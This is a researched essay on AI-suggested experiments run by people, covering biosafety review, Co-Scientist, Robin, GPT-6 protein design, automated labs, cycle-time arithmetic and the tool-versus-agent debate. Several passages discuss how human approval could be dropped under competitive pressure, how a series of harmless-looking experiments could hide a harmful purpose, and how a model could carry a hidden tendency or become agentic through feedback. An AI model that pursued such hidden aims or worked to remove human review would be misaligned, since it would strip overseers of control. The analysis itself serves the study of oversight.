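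*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the federal agency that prepares for health emergencies, says that every party involved must review the research and attest that it is not prohibited before funding or work can proceed. Lead researchers must attest in writing. A false statement can make them ineligible for federal life-science funds for up to five years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to publish guidance. In the meantime, NIH kept projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold.

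Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the earlier rules centred on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new ones focus on what the research could lead to. The new focus suits experiments suggested by AI, which might involve an unlisted organism. It also makes reviewers' work harder, because they must predict the consequences of something new.

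The policy treats designing an organism differently from making one. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes a passage that exempts purely computational research from the ban, even when it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create a dangerous agent from such a design. In a human-run loop, software could therefore suggest the experiment without triggering formal review, which would begin when a person proposed to carry it out.

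Research on people comes under separate regulations, known in the United States as the Common Rule. An institutional review board must approve most federally funded studies of human subjects before they begin. The board has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution. It checks that the study minimises risks to participants, that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that participants give informed consent unless the rules allow an exception. It can also suspend a study it has approved.

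These boards are set up to judge ethics and danger to participants, not hidden purposes. Under the Common Rule, they are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. If a series of harmless studies gave someone a powerful way to manipulate people, a board could follow its rules and approve every one.

Many experiments would get neither kind of review. The nerve-cell test would not make a pathogen more dangerous, and a board would not normally consider cells that researchers cannot trace to a living donor. The laboratory's own safety officer would probably decide whether to approve it.

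Refusing research also has drawbacks. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warned that restricting carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. If managers punish reviewers only for approving bad experiments, reviewers have a reason to refuse good ones.

### Why approval is still worth having

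Human approval is useful even when the reviewer cannot foresee the problem, because each step in a human-run loop waits for someone to decide to act. If the first dish gives off an unexpected vapour, the technician can stop and the officer can withdraw her approval before anyone prepares the second. This slows the work, but it gives people a chance to respond to hazards that neither they nor the Predictor anticipated.

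Approval also leaves a record. If the laboratory keeps each protocol with the alternatives, the estimated risk and the officer's reasons, someone can later read 20 approvals together and notice a purpose the experiments share. This is probably the best way for people to catch a hidden purpose, although several of the experiments may be complete by then.

The third benefit is that a particular person is responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other things, so a reviewer who must answer for her decision may check the experiment more carefully. But it would be unfair to hold her responsible for a reaction that only the Predictor could have foreseen. The laboratory can reasonably expect her to ask the Predictor about hazards, read the history of related experiments and write down why she approved this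 one.

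## What has come of research in which AI suggests and people run the experiments?

The best-documented attempts at a human-run loop come from Google and FutureHouse, an AI research laboratory in San Francisco. Each built software that reads the scientific literature and proposes drugs for a disease. People then tested some of those drugs on human cells, and several worked in these tests. *Nature* published both studies on 19 May 2026. Both teams say that a scientist would always be in the loop, according to Nature Asia, but one team left more decisions to its scientists than the other did.

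### Choosing from the AI's list

Google's system, Co-Scientist, is a group of language-model agents built on the company's Gemini models. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, describe how it works. A researcher states a goal, some agents propose hypotheses, and others criticise and rewrite them. A tournament then compares the hypotheses in pairs to decide which ones to develop further. Most of the repetition happens inside the software, before anyone starts an experiment. (An earlier chemistry system has almost the same name, Coscientist, but *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that the two are unrelated.)

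The team first looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Co-Scientist listed 30 candidates. Oncologists picked five to test in the laboratory, and three worked against leukaemia cells.

The team also tested three candidates that it classed as novel for this cancer, and one of them, a compound called KIRA6, worked. With only eight drugs tested, the difference between three successes in five and one in three could easily be due to chance, though unfamiliar drugs might be expected to fail more often. Three successes in five tests are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval).

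A drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish may kill other cells too, so the tests included a non-leukaemic cell line to help show whether a drug harms leukaemia cells in particular. The team also tested seven drug combinations in two cell lines, looking for combined effects greater than the drugs' separate effects would predict.

The second problem was liver fibrosis, the scarring that builds up in chronic liver disease. Researchers at Stanford tested three of Co-Scientist's suggestions on small clumps of lab-grown human liver tissue, and two reduced the scarring.

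The third problem needed no new experiment. Researchers at Imperial College London had already worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria, but had not published the answer. When they put the question to Co-Scientist, it proposed the same explanation. *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) described this as a puzzle that had taken humans a decade. That comparison unfairly favors the software, because the people had also done the experiments that showed the explanation was right. One advantage of this case as evidence is that the experiments came first, so the suggestion cannot have influenced how anyone ran or interpreted them.

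Google DeepMind (2026) describes Co-Scientist as a research partner, not a replacement for scientific or clinical expertise, and holds users responsible for any decisions they make using its output. In the leukaemia study, the oncologists had to decide which 25 of the 30 drugs to discard.

### Feeding the results back

FutureHouse's system, Robin, handles more of the cycle. It proposes experiments, analyses the results and uses them to make new proposals. Two other AI agents, Crow and Falcon, search and summarise papers for it, and a third, Finch, writes and runs code to analyse data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. In this disease, a layer of cells behind the retina becomes worse at phagocytosis, the process of swallowing and clearing away debris.

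The work went through these steps:

1. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms behind the disease, each with a laboratory test. It ranked increasing phagocytosis first.
2. It reviewed about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs that might increase phagocytosis, and ranked them.
3. The researchers tested drugs from the top of the list. Finch found that one of them, Y-27632, had worked.
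4. Robin suggested measuring gene activity in treated cells to find out why. The researchers did so, and Finch found that a gene called *ABCA1*, which helps cells to get rid of fats, was three times as active as in untreated cells.
5. Robin proposed a second set of drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. It blocks the same group of enzymes as Y-27632.

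To rank the drugs, a language model compared reports on them two at a time. Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs, and the model judged 300 pairs chosen at random. A standard formula then turned its verdicts into a strength, s, for each drug:

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A drug with a strength of 3 should win three out of four comparisons with a drug of strength 1. The judge's criteria were a strong scientific rationale, good supporting studies and suitable properties as a drug. The ranking therefore favoured drugs that seemed likely to work, whereas LawZero's experiment generator would favour tests that distinguish between theories.

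The gene-activity experiment came closer to testing a theory, but it did not settle the main causal question. The treated cells had also swallowed more, so the extra *ABCA1* activity could be a direct effect of the drug or a result of the swallowing. Ghareeb and colleagues say that further work must establish whether the changes are specific to Y-27632. One possible test is to increase phagocytosis in another way and see whether *ABCA1* activity still rises.

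People did all the bench work. They grew the cells until the cells covered the dish, waited another week, added a drug for an hour and then added fluorescent beads for three hours. For comparison, other cells received only the solvent. A machine measured how brightly the cells glowed, which showed how many beads they had swallowed.

The researchers also changed the experiment. Robin had suggested feeding the cells labelled fragments of photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells whose debris they normally clear away in the eye. The researchers used beads instead because beads were available. This was sensible, but it meant that the experiment measured how many beads the cells took up. The researchers also set the doses, choosing the highest where the literature gave several, and had to work out detailed procedures because Robin supplied only outlines.

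*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project, including building Robin, took two and a half months from the first idea to submitting the paper. The version in *Nature* adds a test in primary human retinal cells and a second idea from Robin, which is to increase phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm with an experimental compound, KL001.

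FutureHouse's accounts differ on how many drugs were in the first round. The 2025 preprint reports five, counting a pair given together as one, while Rodriques and colleagues report ten. The preprint's list of 21 compounds would fit ten treatments in each round. If so, Y-27632 was one success in ten rather than one in five.

A more serious discrepancy is in the size of ripasudil's effect. In the preprint, Finch calculated that the drug increased phagocytosis to 7.5 times the control level. A human scientist who analysed the same data got 1.75 times. The scientist also subtracted background light, but there was too little of it to explain the fourfold gap. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an account of the published paper, gives Finch's figure as 1.89, which is much closer to the scientist's.

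Both analyses indicated that the drug worked, so the mistake would not have changed the next step, though it could have if the laboratory had been comparing two drugs with similar effects. Robin can run Finch ten times and combine the answers, because a single run may make an odd choice about which cells to exclude. Combining runs does not help if they all make the same mistake, and here a person had to provide an independent figure. A laboratory that retrained a Scientist AI on such results would need to label them carefully, recording as fact that Finch's program returned 7.5 but not that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5 times.

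### How new were the discoveries?

Robin's first success had a clear precedent. When the researchers looked into why it had chosen Y-27632, they found that its search had turned up a single paper showing that the drug helped sluggish retinal cells swallow more. Robin contributed by finding this result among hundreds of papers and connecting it to a disease. Drug research could benefit from more of this, since useful findings can go unused for years.

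Ripasudil was less obvious, but not unknown in this area. *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway*, from 2020, had already studied the drug in the same type of cell and discussed the cells' role in macular degeneration. FutureHouse makes the narrower claim that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease, or proposed drugs of this class for that form because they increase phagocytosis.

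*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* warns that readers can mistake a suggestion worth testing for a broader discovery. Robin's preprint invites this mistake by announcing "a novel treatment" for macular degeneration. The experiments support the narrower claim that ripasudil makes cultured retinal cells engulf more beads over three hours, but nobody has yet shown that it preserves people's sight.

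### Counting the failures

OpenAI's protein-design tests of November 2026 involved far more experiments, and most of the designs failed. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's models can design proteins using only reasoning and general-purpose code. GPT-6.2's first task was to design small proteins that would stick to each of five target proteins. For one target, IL-7Rα, the model proposed two ways the proteins might fit together, then wrote code to explore shapes and building blocks that would support either arrangement.

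Specialised biology models turned GPT-6.2's shapes into amino acid sequences and screened the designs to decide which were worth testing. Onava, a protein company, then made and tested the proteins. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the results.

| Task | Tested | Bound the target | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a small binding protein from the target's shape | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
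| Redesign the three binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Redesign fragments of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The second and third tasks were easier because the model began with proteins that already bound their targets. In the first task, results for individual targets varied widely around the average. The Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18 successes for one target and 8, 5, 3 and 1 for the others. If OpenAI divided the designs evenly among the targets, the success rate ranged from about 28 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

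RFdiffusion, a specialised program for designing proteins, achieved 19 per cent in its original paper. The two figures come from different experiments, so they are a poor guide to which program is better. Binding is also only the first requirement for a drug. Researchers would still have to check that a protein does not bind to other targets, stays stable, has the desired biological effect and is safe.

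OpenAI's study is not quite a human-run loop, because software chose which designs to test and the second set of experiments gave the model a different task instead of asking it to improve on its failures. But the study reports its 287 failures on the first task, so its 10.9 per cent success rate there is more informative than a single impressive success would be.

Most other evidence consists of successes, because laboratories rarely write a paper about an AI whose suggestions all failed. Suppose 20 laboratories each try such a system, each with a 10 per cent chance of finding a drug that works in cells. The chance that at least one succeeds and has something to publish is 88 per cent. Readers who see only that paper may conclude that the method usually works. Zitnik describes the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as "still often anecdotal".

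Robin generated hypotheses for macular degeneration and ten other diseases, but its preprint reports laboratory results only for macular degeneration. The other ten lists of hypotheses may be just as good or much worse, and there is no way to tell from a success rate based on one disease.

Some announcements about AI learning "from the lab" involve no new laboratory work. *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026), from the biotechnology company Owkin, reports that agents with access to experimental results found 166 to 185 per cent more of the relevant genes than random selection. The lower figure matches Claude Sonnet 4.6's result in Wainrib and colleagues' study. That study used existing images, so no technician carried out the AI's suggestions.

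### Who deserves the credit?

Even a complete record of successes and failures would not show how much the AI contributed. Of the five leukaemia drugs the oncologists chose from Co-Scientist's list of 30, three worked. If 18 of the 30 would have worked, five chosen at random would also have given three successes on average, so the oncologists' judgement added nothing. If only six would have worked, random choice would have given one success on average, so their judgement tripled the number of successes. Three successes out of five could easily happen in either case. To find out which is closer to the truth, someone would have to test the other 25 drugs, or at least a random sample of them.

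A similar doubt applies to the list itself. Without it, oncologists might still have picked five drugs of which three worked. In that case the AI may have saved them a lot of reading without improving their choice.

A laboratory could separate these contributions by testing three groups of drugs:

- drugs drawn at random from the AI's list
- drugs that experts choose from the AI's list
- drugs that experts choose without seeing the list.

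Comparing the first two groups would measure what expert selection adds, and comparing the last two would measure what the list adds. But the groups would have to be much larger than five. If three of five drugs worked in one group and one of five in another, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time even if both methods were equally good. With the same success rates in groups of 50 (30 successes against 10), the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

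Robin's results are a little easier to attribute to the AI, because the researchers took their first drugs from the top of its ranking, but this also makes the project less of a human-run loop. Rodriques and colleagues even say that Robin autonomously generated all the hypotheses, chose all the experiments and analysed all the data, and that people only carried out the physical experiments.

That overstates Robin's independence. People chose the disease, replaced the photoreceptor fragments with beads, set the doses and told Finch what kind of analysis to perform. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Finch depends heavily on instructions written by experts. In their design, people also decide when a drug is good enough to end the search.

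Experts also influenced the ranking. They compared pairs of Robin's proposals, and another language model used their choices to write the judge's instructions. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice what chance would produce. The judge was also more consistent than the experts, making the same choice 88 per cent of the time when given the same pair again, compared with their 61 per cent. So the ranking was partly a more consistent imitation of the experts' own. This could be very useful to a busy laboratory, but it is weak evidence that the software ranks drugs better than the experts do.

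The division of credit between AI and people matters a great deal in deciding whether to remove the people. If the oncologists tripled the yield, a laboratory that automated their choice could lose two-thirds of its discoveries. The division may hardly matter to someone who only wants new drugs, who can judge the combination of AI and people by whether it finds them.

### Would a system without goals do as well?

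Google, FutureHouse and OpenAI all used language models that act as agents. Co-Scientist's agents debate one another, Robin's agents search the literature and run code, and GPT-6.2 wrote programs to explore its own ideas. Their work is good evidence that people can run the experiments an AI suggests, but it cannot show that a Predictor with no goals would suggest equally good ones.

One encouraging hint from Robin is that, at least in this project, the top layer of the system did not need to make its own plans. FutureHouse first built Robin as an agent that decided which tool to use next, but the researchers noticed that it almost always used the tools in the same order, so they replaced this part with a fixed program. LawZero's Scaffold would have a similar role to that program. Robin's lower layers were still agentic, since Finch continued to decide what code to write and run.

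The ranking could probably be less agentic too. Scaffold code could query the Predictor for the probability that each drug increases phagocytosis by at least half, then sort the drugs by probability, instead of having a judge decide which of two drug reports is stronger. People could also check these forecasts against the results.

Proposing the drugs in the first place would be harder to reproduce. Robin had to choose what to read, identify one relevant paper and infer what it implied for a different disease. In LawZero's design, the Explainer and the Predictor would do this, but nobody has shown that together they can find such connections as well as an agent that searches for them.

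No laboratory result from LawZero had appeared in the news by November 2026, when, according to Be Giant's profile, researchers were still building the system. A direct comparison will have to wait, but the first one would not need new experiments. A Predictor trained only on records from before Robin's project could rank the drugs that FutureHouse later tested. If there were 20 treatments, a random order would put ripasudil in the top five a quarter of the time, so a convincing comparison would need results from many such projects, including the failures that laboratories seldom publish.

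## How much does human execution slow discovery?

How much people slow research down depends on how long everything else takes. A day spent on approval hardly matters if the cells need two weeks, but even an hour would take up most of the cycle if the experiment ran in ten minutes.

### Adding up the cycle

Leaving out retraining for now, the time from one experiment to the next has three parts:

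cycle time = thinking + approval + execution

Thinking means forming theories, suggesting tests and analysing the results. Approval includes the lead researcher's choice of test and the safety officer's decision. Execution is everything that happens at the bench, including the wait for cells to respond.

Speeding up one part helps only in proportion to its share of the total. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who applied the idea to computers with many processors. If one part takes up a share p of the cycle and becomes s times as fast, then:

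speed-up of the whole cycle = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Even if that part becomes instant, the speed-up cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p).

Suppose the nerve-cell laboratory spends 2 days thinking, 1 day on approval and 11 days at the bench. The table shows three changes, each added to the ones before it.

| Change | Thinking | Approval | Bench | Cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 days | 1 day | 11 days | 14 days | 1 |
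| AI makes thinking instant | 0 | 1 day | 11 days | 12 days | 1.2 |
| Robots also do the bench work | 0 | 1 day | 3 days | 4 days | 3.5 |
| The laboratory also drops approval | 0 | 0 | 3 days | 3 days | 4.7 |

The assumption of instant thinking is plausible. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* reports that Co-Scientist and Robin took hours to do reading, reasoning and data analysis that would usually take a research team weeks or months. But instant thinking saves only two of the fourteen days here.

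How much approval slows discovery depends on what the laboratory has already automated. Dropping it saves one day in any version of the cycle, which would make the original laboratory 8 per cent faster and the automated one 33 per cent faster. A check that nobody minded in an ordinary laboratory could therefore become an obvious thing to cut in an automated one.

The same arithmetic applies to research done on computers. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that if AI made an AI company's staff work four times as fast, AI progress would speed up by a factor of only 1.75. In the simple model, this would happen if the staff's work took up 57 per cent of the cycle and everything else, such as waiting for computers, took as long as before.

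### When an experiment takes ten minutes

Now suppose the experiment is a program that runs in ten minutes, and a person takes an hour to approve each run. Approval then takes up 86 per cent of the 70-minute cycle, and dropping it would make the research seven times as fast.

The real gap would be wider because people don't work around the clock. The laboratory that requires approval would finish six runs in an eight-hour day, while software running day and night without approval would finish 144.

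In Rowstron and Chadha's virtual worlds, their system, Albert, could run fast experiments like these for up to 24 hours. One model used about 159 of them while searching for the best mixture of ingredients. If a person had spent an hour approving each one, approval alone would have taken about four working weeks.

Relying on humans to run experiments therefore slows discovery only a little in much of biology, but a great deal in fields where computers can run the experiments, including much of AI research. Slow approval can still add a long delay, even when the experiment itself is slow. If the nerve-cell test needed approval from a committee that took 30 days to reply, the cycle would grow from 14 days to 43, and approval would account for 70 per cent of it.

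Approval may take a day because the officer needs that long to think, or because the protocol sits in her inbox. If she can assess it properly in 20 minutes, the laboratory could save most of the day by having someone on call, without weakening the check.

### Hands, decisions and waiting

People spend time on the manual work of an experiment, such as moving liquids and loading machines, and on deciding which test to run and whether it is safe. If the experiment uses cells, they also need time to grow, and they grow at the same pace whoever looks after them.

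Robots can take over much of the manual work, and they can work all 168 hours of the week, whereas a technician works about 40. Connecting the machines has been an obstacle because most laboratory devices cannot communicate with one another. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a shared specification that lets AI agents operate microscopes, robotic arms and other equipment. The company says the specification cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes.

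A laboratory can automate the manual work and still have people make the decisions. In the table, robots with human approval reach a speed-up of 3.5, compared with 4.7 for robots without it, so keeping human approval preserves about three-quarters of the speed of full automation. The laboratory would still lose the technician at the bench, who might notice an unexpected vapour and stop the experiment.

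Some delays would remain even if robots did everything. In Robin's tests, the researchers left the retinal cells for a week before treating them for about four hours. A robot could carry out the treatment at any hour, but the cells would still need a week beforehand.

Experiments in other subjects take far longer. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, so a study of whether a drug extends its life takes about that long. A clinical trial that measures five-year survival needs at least five years of follow-up. A month spent on approval would add less than 2 per cent to that time.

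Researchers can sometimes shorten the wait by measuring something that changes earlier, such as tumour size instead of patient survival. This makes the evidence weaker, because a drug may shrink tumours without helping people live longer.

### How far can batches make up for a slow cycle?

A laboratory that has to wait twelve days for one result can run many tests during that time. In the earlier search for a toxic dose, to within one part in 1,024 of the possible range, this would reduce the number of rounds but increase the total number of tests. A round of m evenly spaced tests divides the remaining range into m + 1 parts, and the results show which part contains the threshold.

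The table compares a human-run loop that takes 12 days per round, with AI doing the thinking, and a closed loop that takes 3.

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Human-run loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 120 days | 30 days |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 60 days | 15 days |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 24 days | 6 days |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 12 days | 3 days |

The human-run laboratory runs 31 tests at a time and finishes in 24 days. This is sooner than a closed loop that runs one test at a time, but it takes 62 tests instead of 10. A closed loop that uses batches of the same size is four times as fast as the human-run laboratory. The times in the table are also based on the assumption that a bigger round takes no longer, which is reasonable for 31 dishes but not for 1,023 that a technician has to prepare by hand.

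The extra tests are needed because a batch loses adaptivity, the chance to use each result when choosing the next test. In a batch of 31, the laboratory chooses every dose before seeing any results. When the goal is to find a simple threshold, this wastes only some dishes. The loss is greater when a surprising result would have changed the direction of the research.

A mixture of the two approaches may work well. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to find the law governing a three-variable system, where sparse early data could miss a narrow feature. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the correct law in all ten trials where it took enough measurements in the right region. The hard part was looking there. The paper recommends spreading early experiments across wide unmeasured gaps, then concentrating on anything odd. A human-run laboratory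 could do the same with one large, varied batch followed by smaller ones.

Batches also reduce the time spent on approval per experiment. If an officer spends an hour approving 60 of the ten-minute software runs together, and they run one after another, approval falls from 86 per cent of the total time to 9 per cent. This works best when the runs differ only in a number, such as the dose, because she can then judge the whole range at once, whereas she would have only a minute for each of 60 unrelated experiments.

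### What have automated laboratories achieved?

The robot scientist Adam, which Ross King and colleagues described in 2009, studied which yeast genes produce certain enzymes. Adam could start more than a thousand experiments a day, but each took up to five days because the yeast had to grow. Automation greatly increased the number of results but didn't make any single result arrive much sooner.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. King and colleagues then checked its conclusions by hand and in the literature, and found that earlier work had already provided strong evidence for six of the hypotheses. Adam had treated these six as open because its database was incomplete, so its robots spent time on questions that a literature search could have answered.

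Checking caused more trouble at the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley. Its builders reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, or about 2.4 a day. The next year, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the software had misread X-ray measurements and that about two-thirds of the successes were probably known compounds whose atoms are arranged less regularly than the software had assumed. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

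The A-Lab's speed is hard to interpret without counting the time it takes to identify what it made. If an expert took a day to check each compound, checking all 41 would take more than twice as long as making them did.

The best recent figures come from a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe their search for cheaper mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 designed plates of mixtures, software checked that the equipment could carry out each design, and robots prepared and measured the mixtures. The results then went back to GPT-5. Over six rounds in six months, the system tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates and cut the cost of the protein by 40 per cent, from $698 to $422 a gram.

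Testing the mixtures in batches made this possible. Each reaction was meant to run for 20 hours, so testing all the mixtures one after another would have taken 67 years. The first round alone covered 7,502 of them.

Rounds in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) took a month on average, even though the paper argues that autonomous laboratories remove the iteration bottleneck in much of life science. The reaction itself takes 20 hours, less than 3 per cent of a month. Even with dozens of plates to process, reaction time cannot explain most of the length of a round.

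During those months, people prepared and loaded the chemicals. After GPT-5's notes showed that repeated measurements disagreed, they changed some of the solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately. They bought ingredients the model had suggested, redesigned the DNA and improved the cell extract. Before the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 internet access and a rival team's paper. Performance jumped in that round, but Smith and colleagues credit all these changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from faster cycles.

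The final cost figure also depended on tests that people ran by hand in small tubes. The cheapest mixture produced about ten times as much protein per litre in the tubes as in the robots' plates, probably because more oxygen reached it.

Formal human approval would have added little delay. One extra day for each of the six rounds would have lengthened the project by about 3 per cent. Even an hour of review for every plate would have taken about 18 hours a week for one person, who could have reviewed some plates while others were running. It is hard to argue from this project that research in biology would be too slow if people stayed involved in its decisions.

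Few fields have reached even this level of automation. Scripps AI Enablement's *The autonomous AI scientist landscape*, a survey of 65 systems, finds that closed loops on physical equipment are most common in chemistry and materials science. In biology, it lists many systems whose ideas have passed laboratory tests, including Co-Scientist and Robin, but people did much of the testing. Cost is one reason, although it varies widely. The survey includes a robot for handling biological samples that costs about $800, but in Peter Hall's article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Stanford's James Zou says that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. He also says that experiments on animals are much harder to automate than chemistry.

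### Do scientists now have more ideas than they can test?

If AI speeds up thinking but not bench work, untested ideas should pile up. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

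About 44 per cent also said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years, though that stage is not always laboratory work. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint. In the physical sciences and engineering, the share was about a third.

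Checking the AI's work takes time too. Nearly half of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time verifying its output. A separate study of 1,819 academics, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), found that they followed up after about a third of their requests to ChatGPT, for example to correct or clarify the answer.

These results fit the model, but they are weaker evidence than a measurement of how long experiments take. The scientists in the Codreanu survey reported their own experience, and Hall notes that recruiting them through online panels may have over-represented frequent AI users. The survey also did not assess the quality of the hypotheses. A backlog would be a strong reason to buy robots if the hypotheses were good, but a reason to choose more carefully if they were bad. Choosing better experiments could help a slow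 laboratory more than a fast one, since each round it avoids saves more time.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) uses an economic model based on how researchers spend their time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports the main estimates. If AI did all the non-physical work, output would rise by 15 to 16 times in computing, mathematics and statistics, but by only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical work. With today's AI, the estimated gain is 1.96 times in computing and 1.41 times in chemistry.

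If a researcher spends 40 per cent of her time on physical work, Amdahl's law gives a maximum speedup of 2.5 times, somewhat below Anthropic's estimate. But Anthropic's model estimates how much science a fixed budget could produce, while Amdahl's law gives the time needed to complete a fixed set of steps. Hiring more technicians can double a laboratory's output without making any culture grow faster. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, points out that Anthropic's figures are scenarios, not forecasts.

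### Waiting for the model to learn

LawZero's design adds a delay that most automated laboratories do not have. The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset, so it learns from a new result only when engineers train another version. LawZero is still building the system, so nobody knows how long this would take, but training a leading language model can take weeks or months.

Suppose retraining takes 30 days. If the engineers retrained the Predictor after every 12-day round, the cycle would grow to 42 days, and retraining would take far more time than human approval. Retraining after every tenth round would add an average of only three days per round. But the Predictor would then run for up to ten rounds without being trained on the latest results, so in the search for a toxic dose, it would keep outputting the same middle dose.

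Training a new version while the next experiments run would keep the laboratory running, but each version would still be two or three rounds out of date when it was ready. A closed loop could finish 4,320 of the ten-minute software experiments during one 30-day training run.

Starting each version from the previous one's weights might save much of this time, but could pass on a hidden tendency.

The faster solution is to give the Predictor recent results as context for each question, which the 2026 design allows. The Predictor could then suggest a new dose minutes after the technician reported the result of the last one, and engineers could retrain it once or twice a year. No one knows how well it would use results given as context.

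Putting new results in the model's context instead of retraining it relies more on the people involved. It creates the feedback that Bengio and colleagues warned could turn a Scientist AI into an agent, except that a person still chooses each experiment. Slow retraining would have given the engineers weeks to notice a problem between versions, but this shortcut leaves only the time the lead researcher takes to choose the next experiment.

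## Will competition push laboratories to remove the human step?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI should be a "tool" that advises people, not an "agent" that acts. Critics replied that people would turn tools into agents because agents are more useful. The same argument applies to an AI that relies on people to run its experiments, and it depends on three claims: software learns more when it runs its own experiments, the laboratories that use it profit from the extra learning, and rival laboratories cannot agree to keep the human step.

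### Tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) described a tool as something that uses the data it already has to calculate which action would best serve a given aim, then explains the result to the user. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the action. He argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so they can build the tool instead.

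Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to collect data, which is a way of acting. He answered that it could treat its existing data as fixed and recommend to people what else to collect, and why. This is close to the human-run loop that Bengio described eleven years later. But Karnofsky did not expect people to review every suggestion forever. He thought programmers could remove particular review steps, one field at a time, once experience showed that the system worked as intended.

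Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, pointed out in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that most software does not ask for permission. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without consulting the driver, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. Programmers usually leave people out because getting human advice takes too much time or money, or because the advice adds too little.

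Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check a tool's advice. If an AI predicts that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, nobody can tell from reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted. This is less of a problem in a laboratory, where an experiment can test the prediction, but someone still has to decide whether the experiment is safe to run.

The writer Gwern Branwen made the fullest case against tool AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Half of the case is economic and applies Amdahl's law. As software speeds up the other steps, the person takes up a growing share of the time, so the employer has more to gain from replacing them. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people and computers play as teams. At first, the people chose most of the moves. Later they picked from the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 teams were increasingly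 losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The other half is that an agent can look for the examples that will teach it most and run experiments to get them, while a tool has only the data it receives. Gwern adds that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to only answer questions.

*Tools want to become agents* suggests another way laboratories could come to remove the human step. If someone asks a tool for the best plan, the plan may be to use the tool itself as an agent, since it is one of the most capable resources its owner has. This could happen even with an honest Predictor, because if a manager asked it whether research would go faster without the safety officer, the correct answer might be yes.

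### Does a closed loop learn more?

Gwern is right that choosing data well can save a great deal of work, but a human-run loop can do this too. The step-by-step search for a toxic dose saves just as many tests whether a robot or a technician adds the compound. The main drawback of using people is that they are slower, and they sometimes turn down a good suggestion.

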